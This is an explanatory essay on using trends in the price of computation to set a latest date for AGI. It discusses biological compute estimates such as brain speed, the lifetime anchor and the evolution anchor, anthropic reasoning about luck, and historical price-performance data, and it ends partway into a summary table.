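# Can Moore's law set an upper bound on when AGI arrives?

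## How a computing trend becomes a latest date for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody can yet predict when it will arrive from an understanding of how to build it, so since the 1980s some researchers have tried to estimate a date from the growth of computing power, which is easier to measure. Some of them estimate the latest date AGI could arrive rather than the likely one. They argue that computation keeps getting cheaper, so eventually there will be enough of it to build AGI even by very wasteful methods, and AGI should have arrived by then.

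Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, condensed older versions of the argument, which they credit to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, into two premises. The first is that hardware will deliver inexpensive processing power beyond that of the human brain within several decades. The second is that, given such hardware, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades. It follows that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060. Sandberg's blog post about the same talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives looser numbers, with cheap human-level processors by, say, 2040 and human-level AI within thirty years of that. Sandberg found the hardware premise pretty plausible and observed that critics usually attack the software premise.

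Authors also differ on which event they are dating. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires only a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, require one that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. A system might meet the lower standard years before the higher one, so two forecasters who use the same hardware figures can still be predicting different events.

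A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Forecasters measure an amount of computation in FLOP and a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The two units are easy to mix up because forecasters use both. Some estimates concern how fast a computer must run to keep pace with a brain, and others concern how much computation it takes to *train* a system, which means letting it adjust itself over an enormous number of examples until it performs well. Because the quantities are so large, people count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000, and one doubling is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

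### Three things called Moore's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on microchips was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Strictly speaking, Moore's law describes this trend in transistors.

For someone forecasting AGI, the amount of computation money can buy matters more than the number of transistors on a chip. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) proposed using "Moore's law" to mean the exponential growth of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar, because computers might keep improving by means other than smaller transistors. In a 2000 postscript, he added that the relevant figure is how much computation, say, $100 million can buy, not the speed of individual processors. The argument for a latest date relies on this version of Moore's law, which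 tracks computation per dollar, or price-performance.

People also apply the name "Moore's law" to the computation used in the largest AI training runs, which has grown much faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year or a doubling every 5.2 months. Cheaper chips account for only part of this growth, because developers also buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

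Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, showed why the difference matters for extrapolation. The largest experiments were then doubling in size every 3.5 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, while the cost of a unit of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold in little more than a year. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and took 1% of US economic output, or $200 billion, as the most that a government might spend on one experiment. He calculated that the trend would reach that ceiling in five or six years. Epoch AI's more recent growth rate is lower than the one he examined, but still nearly three times the fastest rate of price decline he cites. The constraint remains. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a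 year, and that the leading developers have been expanding faster than the world's total supply of AI computation, which they can do only until they hold most of that supply.

The fast rate is reasonable for forecasting the next two or three years, but using it over forty years would be a mistake because most of the growth would have to come from budgets larger than the world economy.

### The waiting time

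Let R be the compute requirement, the computation that would suffice to build AGI by some given method. Let C be the computation that a well-funded project can afford today, and let g be the growth of affordable computation in orders of magnitude per year. After t years a project can afford C × 10^(gt). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms to base ten gives the wait:

t = (log R − log C) / g

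In an invented example, a project today can afford 10²⁷ FLOP, and the chosen method needs 10³³. (The first figure is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.) The gap is 33 − 27 = 6 orders of magnitude. If affordable computation grows by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 6 / 0.15 = 40 years. That growth rate means a tenfold gain about every 6.7 years, the pace Shulman and Bostrom reported for commodity computers in 2012.

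Errors in R and g affect the date differently. At a growth rate of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, needing ten times as much computation delays the date by a little under seven years, whatever the size of the original gap. If growth is 0.10 orders a year instead, the wait rises from 40 years to 60, and the delay would be longer still for a larger gap. Forecasters therefore have more reason to worry about the trend than about a tenfold error in their estimate of the brain's computation.

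Growth may also stop. Suppose price-performance improves by three orders of magnitude and no further. After twenty years the project can buy 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what the method needs, and it can never buy more on the same budget. Better hardware alone is then never enough, so somebody must either spend a thousand times as much or find a method that needs a thousand times less compute. The formula cannot show this because it divides by a g that stays constant throughout the wait.

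Bostrom's 1998 paper applies this calculation to computing speeds. He estimated that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ operations per second, based on Moravec's study of the retina, and 10¹⁷, based on counting signals across every synapse. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one in 2015 or 2024. The formula gives 16 or 24 years for the high figure, so his dates are a year or two late, but the difference hardly matters at this precision.

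### When the date is an upper bound

Nothing in the formula makes its answer a *latest* date. For that, any errors in the inputs have to lie on the safe side.

R must not be an underestimate, or the resulting date could be too early to serve as an upper bound. An overestimate does no harm. If AGI in the invented example turns out to need only 10³⁰ FLOP, the hardware is ready twenty years early and the bound still holds. This is why very high estimates of R are of interest. The highest equates R with all the computation done by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. For g, it is safer to guess too low, and the rate has to hold as an average over the entire wait, including the decades for which no data exist.

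An upper bound on AGI's arrival date still holds if AGI arrives earlier. *Bio Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, used biological estimates of R to forecast transformative AI (AI whose effect on the world is comparable to the industrial revolution). According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast's central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. That counts against the 2050s as a best guess but not as a latest date, though a bound decades after the event would not have been very useful.

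The hardest condition for the waiting time to be a bound on AGI is that people must know how to turn R computation into AGI by the time they can afford it, because R is always the amount that *some* method requires. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters, treats the timing of AGI as depending on computing power over time, progress in knowledge of cognition and algorithms, and the computing power needed at any given level of knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that only the first follows a steady line on a graph, and that ignorance of either of the others is enough to invalidate the prediction.

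This seems right as an objection to a predicted date, but an upper bound doesn't require a forecast of future discoveries. If engineers already had a method that lacked only fast enough computers, later discoveries might reveal one that needed less computing power, but they could not raise the requirement of the known method, which would remain a ceiling. It is hard to name such a method. The usual candidate is natural selection, because it produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom state the premise that computers will become fast enough to recreate, with genetic algorithms (programs that vary and select candidate solutions over many generations), the optimization that natural selection performed in our past. They add that this works only if evolution was not extraordinarily lucky, which we can't infer from our existence alone, because the inhabitants of a lucky planet would also find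 that they had evolved.

Methods closer to current practice also need more than computing power, though their other requirements are more mundane. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the Bio Anchors date as the point when AI developers can afford to train a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks humans do. He acknowledges that this assumes computing power is the bottleneck. Training also takes researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task. He says this might be prohibitively difficult to set up for a task like doing original science.

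Without a known method for building AGI, the calculation dates only the hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, defines "human-level" hardware as machines that perform as many computations as a brain for no more than it costs to run one, and cautions that the implications of reaching that level are not straightforward. A forecaster also has to estimate how long the software will take. In the argument that Shulman and Sandberg describe, it takes two decades of work once the hardware is cheap. Bostrom assumed that hardware and software would develop in parallel, so AGI would arrive only when both were ready, and offered "a wild guess: something like fifteen years" for neuroscience to supply the principles. His hardware forecast did well. By October 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, passing the lower of his two brain estimates, but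 he recorded in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Chalmers concluded that software is the biggest bottleneck and that hardware extrapolation is not a good guide, although he still gave human-level AI before 2100 a probability somewhat above one half.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky grants that the method ignores factors that are almost certain to be significant, but argues that it still constrains what one can sensibly believe. If computation stops being the obstacle, he reasons, people will have strong incentives, and several decades, to deal with whatever the obstacle is by then. He would be "significantly surprised" to see no transformative AI by 2100. Yet he puts the probability that it arrives by then at only about two in three, and says he could sympathize with someone who put it at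 one in three. This upper bound is soft because AGI's absence by that year would call for an explanation, but several explanations are already easy to think of.

Even a perfect method and unlimited hardware would not guarantee that anyone builds AGI. Chalmers says his own conclusions hold only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and any latest date for AGI needs the same qualification.

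### Hardware as a lower bound

People have also used the same figures to argue that AGI could not arrive before a certain date. Bostrom explained the disappointments of the 1970s and 1980s this way. AI researchers were working with about 10⁶ operations per second and he thought at least 10¹⁴ were necessary, so he argued that they could not have succeeded, whatever their ideas.

A lower bound on the arrival date needs a different R, an amount of computation that every possible method must exceed rather than one that is enough for at least one workable method. The safe choice is now to round R down and g up, the reverse of what an upper bound requires. If someone could prove that every method needs at least 10²⁹ FLOP, and if affordable computation could grow by at most 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the project in the invented example would have to wait at least seven years. This is compatible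 with the upper bound of forty years, which means that AGI arrives within forty years, not that it takes that long.

An estimate of the human brain's computation may be neither kind of R. Yudkowsky is confident that someone who really understood the problem could build a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. Part of his case is that chips can run billions of sequential steps per second, while neurons manage at most a few hundred and compensate by working in parallel. If he is right, the brain's computation is not a floor. It isn't necessarily a ceiling either, because matching the brain's speed doesn't provide its program, and producing that program by training may take vastly more computation than running it.

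### How long the trend has to last

The demands on R and g conflict. A higher R makes it more believable that the computation would suffice, but each added order of magnitude lengthens the time for which prices must keep falling. In an extreme case, Shulman and Bostrom judged that even a century of Moore's law would not supply enough computation for a straightforward simulation of the evolution of nervous systems. Bostrom had earlier doubted that Moore's law has much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. At the doubling times he used, fifteen years adds between 3 and 4.5 orders of magnitude, compared with little more than two at the slower rate in the invented example.

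Few people expect the trend to run for a century. Without that assumption, the strength of the upper bound depends on whether the growth we can count on would reach a defensible value of R, and whether anyone would know how to use that much computation.

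## Biological estimates of how much computation would be enough

Forecasters use biology to estimate the compute requirement in two ways. Some estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do a brain's work, and existing machines can reach those speeds. Others estimate how much computation it took for evolution to produce the brain, and prices would have to fall for a century or more to make that much computation affordable. An upper bound on when AGI arrives needs something closer to the second kind of estimate, which is much harder to make.

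### The speed of a brain

Moravec, a roboticist, began with the retina because robot vision programs could already do part of what it does, picking out edges in an image, with a known amount of computation. As Bostrom describes the method, Moravec worked out how much computation would match a single retinal neuron and multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain. This gave about 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 1,000 per neuron.

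For his own estimate, Bostrom assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections) each, and that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, at 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

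The lower figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second assumes, as Bostrom himself pointed out, that programmers can replace each block of about a thousand neurons with a program that does the same work with less computation. If they could only learn to do that by building a whole brain first, the reduction would come too late to help produce AGI. The higher figure, 10¹⁷, is therefore the better one for an upper bound.

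For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He put most weight on adding up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do, which gave a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He trusted scaling from the retina less, partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. Some recent neural network models of retinal neurons also suggest higher numbers than Moravec's. He calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information.

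Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures. An upper bound only requires showing that some amount of computation is enough, which he noted is easier than showing that it is strictly necessary.

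Computers had already reached most of this range when Carlsmith wrote. A $10,000 graphics chip ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷. But a brain-sized program also needs enough memory. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses in a brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

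### Running a brain and producing one

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and training one means running it many times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself during training.

The simplest way to estimate training computation from the brain's speed is to treat childhood as the training run. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* describes how Cotra did this in Bio Anchors. She multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, and got 10²⁴ FLOP, which she estimated would have cost about $10 million in 2019.

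A lifetime's computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP, is too low to be a safe value for R, the computation that would suffice. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times more, an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 does not match humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One possible reason is that children don't start from nothing. Bostrom observed that the brain has a genetically coded structure at birth, and that neuroscience could not say how much of that structure a simulation would have to preserve. He thought the evidence was against each mental ability relying on its own elaborate inborn wiring. If the abilities do rely on such wiring, however, most of the work of producing a mind took place over the history of the species, and a lifetime's computation doesn't include it.

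### Rerunning evolution

The natural way to include evolution's work is to count all of it. Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in a year. They started with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago, because engineers can skip the earlier stages. For example, computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that cells use to obtain energy.

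Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than animals because an evolutionary algorithm has to test every candidate, which is usually the step that takes the most computation, and testing a candidate mind plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Insects have most of the neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, yields 10²⁴ neurons. This is a deliberate overestimate, since many smaller insects have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which makes 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

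The computer must simulate 10²⁵ neurons, and it must run a billion times faster than real time to simulate a billion years in one year. Each FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time therefore adds 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s to the total. How much computation a neuron needs depends on how much of its biology must be simulated, which nobody knows. The table does this calculation for the neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom list. Its last column gives the time needed to reach each total from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the speed of the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, at their rate of 6.7 years per order of magnitude.

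| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Wait from 2012 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 121 to 127 |
| Very simple single neuron | 10³ | 10³⁷ | 141 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, with realistic electrical behavior | 10⁶ | 10⁴⁰ | 161 |
| Detailed model with many compartments per neuron | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 181 to 188 |

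Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end agrees with their inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times lower than the least computationally demanding model they mention would imply. They do not explain the difference.

At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, a century of growth adds about 15 orders, taking the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s machine to 10³¹ FLOP/s. That only just reaches the bottom of their published range. The top is 13 orders higher, which would take another 87 years. If the bottom is really 10³⁴, a century of growth falls three orders short of it. This is consistent with their conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. They acknowledge that buying more machines, specializing them or running them for longer than a year could add a few orders.

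### Savings from smarter search

Nobody would need to copy evolution so faithfully, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways it was inefficient at doing so. A larger brain uses more energy and delays an animal's maturity, so natural selection often works against intelligence. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection on Earth was driven by contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests, and could step in when the search got stuck.

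They think such improvements would save many orders of magnitude but found no basis for saying whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders. That range is wide enough to allow almost any date. With the very simple neuron model, which needs 10³⁷ FLOP/s, saving 5 orders cuts the wait from 141 years to 107, and saving 10 cuts it to 74. Saving 25 lowers the requirement to 10¹² FLOP/s, which a supercomputer had already passed in 1997.

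An upper bound cannot include savings that nobody has demonstrated. Without them, R is more likely to be high enough, but the date is more than a century away. Subtracting ten orders of magnitude on a hunch brings the date close enough to be interesting, but R may then be too low, so the date is no longer an upper bound. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that anyone could reduce their figure enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

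They also discuss an argument that needs no figure for computation. If blind evolution could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, so clever engineers will probably solve it before too long. In support, Shulman's lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, give examples of things that evolution finds hard and people find relatively easy, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, because people can plan and use theories while evolution tries small random changes. This is a reason to think AGI is feasible, but it can't be combined with a price trend to give a date, because it gives no value for R.

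### The evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors), Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Her largest estimate, the evolution anchor, simplifies Shulman and Bostrom's calculation. It is a total amount of computation, not a speed, so it doesn't depend on how long the computation takes.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out its three inputs. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. The average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed about 10⁴ FLOP/s. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any one time. Multiplying the last two gives 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the nervous systems on Earth, and over 10¹⁶ seconds that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. (A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but a factor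 of three is trivial here.)

Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's speeds by the 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives totals that can be compared with Cotra's. Their least computationally demanding neuron model, at 10³⁴ FLOP/s, requires about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, almost the same as Cotra's total. Their most detailed model requires about 3 × 10⁵¹. The evolution anchor is the highest figure in Bio Anchors, but it is near the bottom of the range of estimates for simulations with different amounts of biological detail.

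Even so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is a little over 14 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. At 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the rate Shulman and Bostrom used, closing that gap would take about 95 years if budgets and algorithms stayed as they are.

The anchor is an upper bound on R only if human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection at turning computation into intelligence, so Ahuja and Schmidt call it a soft upper bound. They also distinguish the amount of computation evolution used from the amount people would need to produce human-level intelligence by an evolution-like method on computers. The 10⁴¹ FLOP is an estimate of the first amount, and several critics think the second would be larger.

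### Worlds and bodies

The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by neurons. In a review of Bio Anchors that Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, Jennifer Lin listed three other things that a rerun of evolution would need. The first is an environment for the animals, which a programmer would have to supply. The second is bodies, or at least senses and limbs, so that better brains lead to better survival. The third is a search over the same variety of brain designs that evolution explored, including brains with elaborate feedback loops and brains that rewire themselves during life. Lin thought that this variety was much greater than in the algorithms of 2020, in ways researchers did not know how to specify. A search over a narrower set of designs might therefore never produce a human-level brain, even with 10⁴¹ FLOP.

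Simulating the environment could take a negligible or an overwhelming amount of computation. Nuño Sempere, another critic, suggested two reference points: the video game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere, which Ahuja and Schmidt put at about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. They calculate that running these for the whole of evolutionary history would add 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP respectively, at most a few trillionths of the anchor. But that assumes all the animals can share one copy of the world. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own Minecraft, simulating the worlds would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, tens of millions of times more than simulating the brains.

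A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose gave a much larger estimate. He argued that evolution changes DNA, and that neurons affect this process only through their effect on an animal's survival, as do hearts, stomachs and the weather, so a true upper bound should count the computation needed to simulate the molecules. He allowed one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, and multiplied by a million to cover other life and the surroundings. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt consider one FLOP per atom far too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. At 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, the 19 orders between the evolution anchor and his estimate would take another 127 years, so a forecaster who accepted his estimate would have no useful bound.

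Shulman and Bostrom anticipated the objection and thought it was probably too pessimistic. AI programs already learn in very abstract environments, such as theorem provers and simple games, and an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature would. They also considered avoiding the simulation by putting the evolving minds into robots, but the robots would have to live in real time, and repeating the important steps might take millions of years.

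They are probably right that a simulated environment that takes little compute would be enough, but that is much harder to prove. The evolution anchor is credible because evolution produced intelligence at least once, in the environment it had. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after about fifteen hours, partly because their answer would have rested on a guess about what evolution could possibly take, rather than on what it took.

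### Counting sunlight instead of neurons

Ahuja and Schmidt report that Ege Erdil tried to avoid deciding which parts of nature count as computation by treating the Earth as a computer with a limited energy supply, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space. Dividing the energy supply by this minimum gives a limit of about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a year.

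Erdil then made four deductions:

- 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because one FLOP takes evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- 4 to 5 orders, because real physical systems operate far above the minimum energy
- 2 to 3 orders, because most of the Earth's energy does nothing for evolution
- 2 orders, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and erasing a bit costs more energy at higher temperatures

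That leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years, ten thousand times the evolution anchor.

Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the rates at which a human brain and a human body turn energy into computation. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with the brain's rate and 2 × 10⁴⁰ with the body's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. They regard these figures as conservative limits because most things on Earth process information less efficiently than a human brain.

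The agreement with Cotra is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on the accuracy of some very large deductions. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on about 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, the Earth's whole energy supply over a billion years would give about 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Reducing that to 6 × 10⁴⁰ means deducting between six and seven orders of magnitude for energy that never reached anything like a nervous system. The method also can't settle the dispute about environments, because simulating a process may take far more energy than the process itself. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same point when they say that a computer with the Earth's entire energy supply might still be unable to simulate the Earth.

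### Whether Earth was lucky

All of these estimates assume that a planet like Earth, given a billion years of animal life, will usually produce something as intelligent as a human. If only one such planet in a million does, a programmer should expect to need about a million faithful reruns, which would raise R from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

We can infer very little about how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Shulman compares it with sonar. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that it isn't. But observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. This holds even in the extreme case that Shulman and Bostrom consider, in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence.

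How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from some class, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Everyone in that class comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our existence isn't evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. The *self-indication assumption* adds that one's existence is evidence for theories on which many observers exist. Shulman illustrates this with a radio show that flips a coin, then phones one random number if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should suspect tails. By the same reasoning, we should suspect that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us.

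The second assumption would rescue the evolution anchor almost regardless of the biology. In the extreme case, it makes easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no evidence. The assumption also implies that if there is any chance the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain it does.

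Without it, we have to look for evidence that we wouldn't necessarily see if intelligence had evolved here by luck. One example is intelligence outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent long after their ancestors had separated from ours. Our existence didn't require any of these animals to become intelligent, so the fact that they did suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't very hard.

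This evidence doesn't cover the first or last steps in the evolution of human-level intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some lucky feature that made its brain easy to extend. No other species has independently reached human-level intelligence either. That could be because the last step is hard, or because the first species to get there takes over the planet before another can.

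The other kind of evidence is timing, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years to open will have taken them only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average, because otherwise they would not have finished. Each of the other hard locks will have taken about as long, and about the same amount of time will be left at the end. On Earth, the time left is the 1.1 billion years or so before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Gaps of about that length leave room for only a few hard steps in the evolution of intelligence. With seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would have produced it as early as Earth did. At most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years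 since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The timing of evolution's hard steps limits how many there were but not how hard each was, because given that all of them were completed in time, even a much harder step would be expected to take about as long as the others. For the evolution anchor, which steps were hard matters more. If they all came before nervous systems, such as the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, an engineer who starts with working computers can skip them, and R doesn't change. If one of them was the invention of a neural design that scales up well, R rises, and the more improbable that invention was, the more it rises.

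Erdil tried to estimate this correction by combining Hanson's model, which has about six hard steps, with the idea that many short searches are less useful than one long search of the same total length. He concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which puts the anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP. At 0.15 orders a year, six orders would add 40 years to the wait. He also gave a reason to make no correction. If everything specific to human-level intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, it probably did not include a hard step, because in Hanson's model the last one would have happened about 300 million years ago. Ahuja and Schmidt caution that both conclusions depend heavily on that model.

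## The price record of computation and how far it can be projected

The wait of about 95 years for the evolution anchor depends on Shulman and Bostrom's growth rate of 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. Other measurements range from almost zero to about twice that rate, depending on the period, the kind of chip and what the price covers. These differences are tolerable over ten years but add up to many orders of magnitude over a century.

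### Prices from 1850 to 2006

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled the longest series, with prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. He measures speed relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The cost of a machine includes the capital tied up in it, spread over 2,000 hours of use a year, and an estimate of its running costs. On this measure, computation in 2006 cost about one seven-trillionth of what it had in 1850, after inflation, a fall of nearly 13 orders of magnitude.

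Almost all of the fall in the price of computation came after about 1944. Before 1945 the price declined by only 0.6% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no decline. It then fell by 0.16 orders of magnitude a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 0.28 after 1980. The rate varied more over single decades, dropping to 0.09 between 1975 and 1985 and then jumping to 0.32 in the following decade. Nordhaus could not establish exactly when the slowdown before 1985 began or what caused it.

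He had to join several measures of speed, because early machines could only add and addition alone is a poor test of a modern computer. To check the joined series, he had a 1.7 GHz personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. It was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as a person, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the series, which is close given the range the series covers. The choice of test matters more over short periods. Over eleven months, performance per dollar for the same 30 machines improved at 24% a year on one popular test and 38% a year on another.

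### Processors since 2000

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most computers. The price of computation on CPUs fell by 0.19 orders of magnitude a year from 2000 to 2005, by 0.09 from 2005 to 2015, and by only 0.014 from 2015 to 2022. The last figure is an average of four benchmark tests. On the test of how fast a chip finishes a single floating-point task, computation became more expensive after 2015. On the other three, it kept getting cheaper, by 0.02 to 0.05 orders of magnitude a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work.

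Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks, so their price matters more to AI developers than the price of CPUs. Using data from Epoch AI, Coyle and Hampton found that the price of computation on GPUs fell by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year from 2006 to 2015 and by 0.08 a year from 2015 to 2022.

AI Impacts also found a slowdown. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* puts the improvement in an earlier edition of Nordhaus's data at tenfold every four years in the 1980s and 1990s. Carey quotes an AI Impacts estimate that, in the years up to 2017, the price of the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

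The newest estimate is faster again. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 AI chips from 2023 through 2025 and weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. The average dollar bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. But performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. An estimate based on only the first six quarters would have given a doubling time of about 12 years.

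A nine-year comparison gives the same rate as the three-year one, which covers only one change of chip generation and would be a weak basis for a trend by itself. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which was selling in volume by 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016. That is an increase of about 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

Some of the published rates are in natural logarithms, others in base-ten logarithms or ordinary percentages, which makes them hard to compare. The table converts them all to orders of magnitude.

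| Series | Period | Orders of magnitude a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
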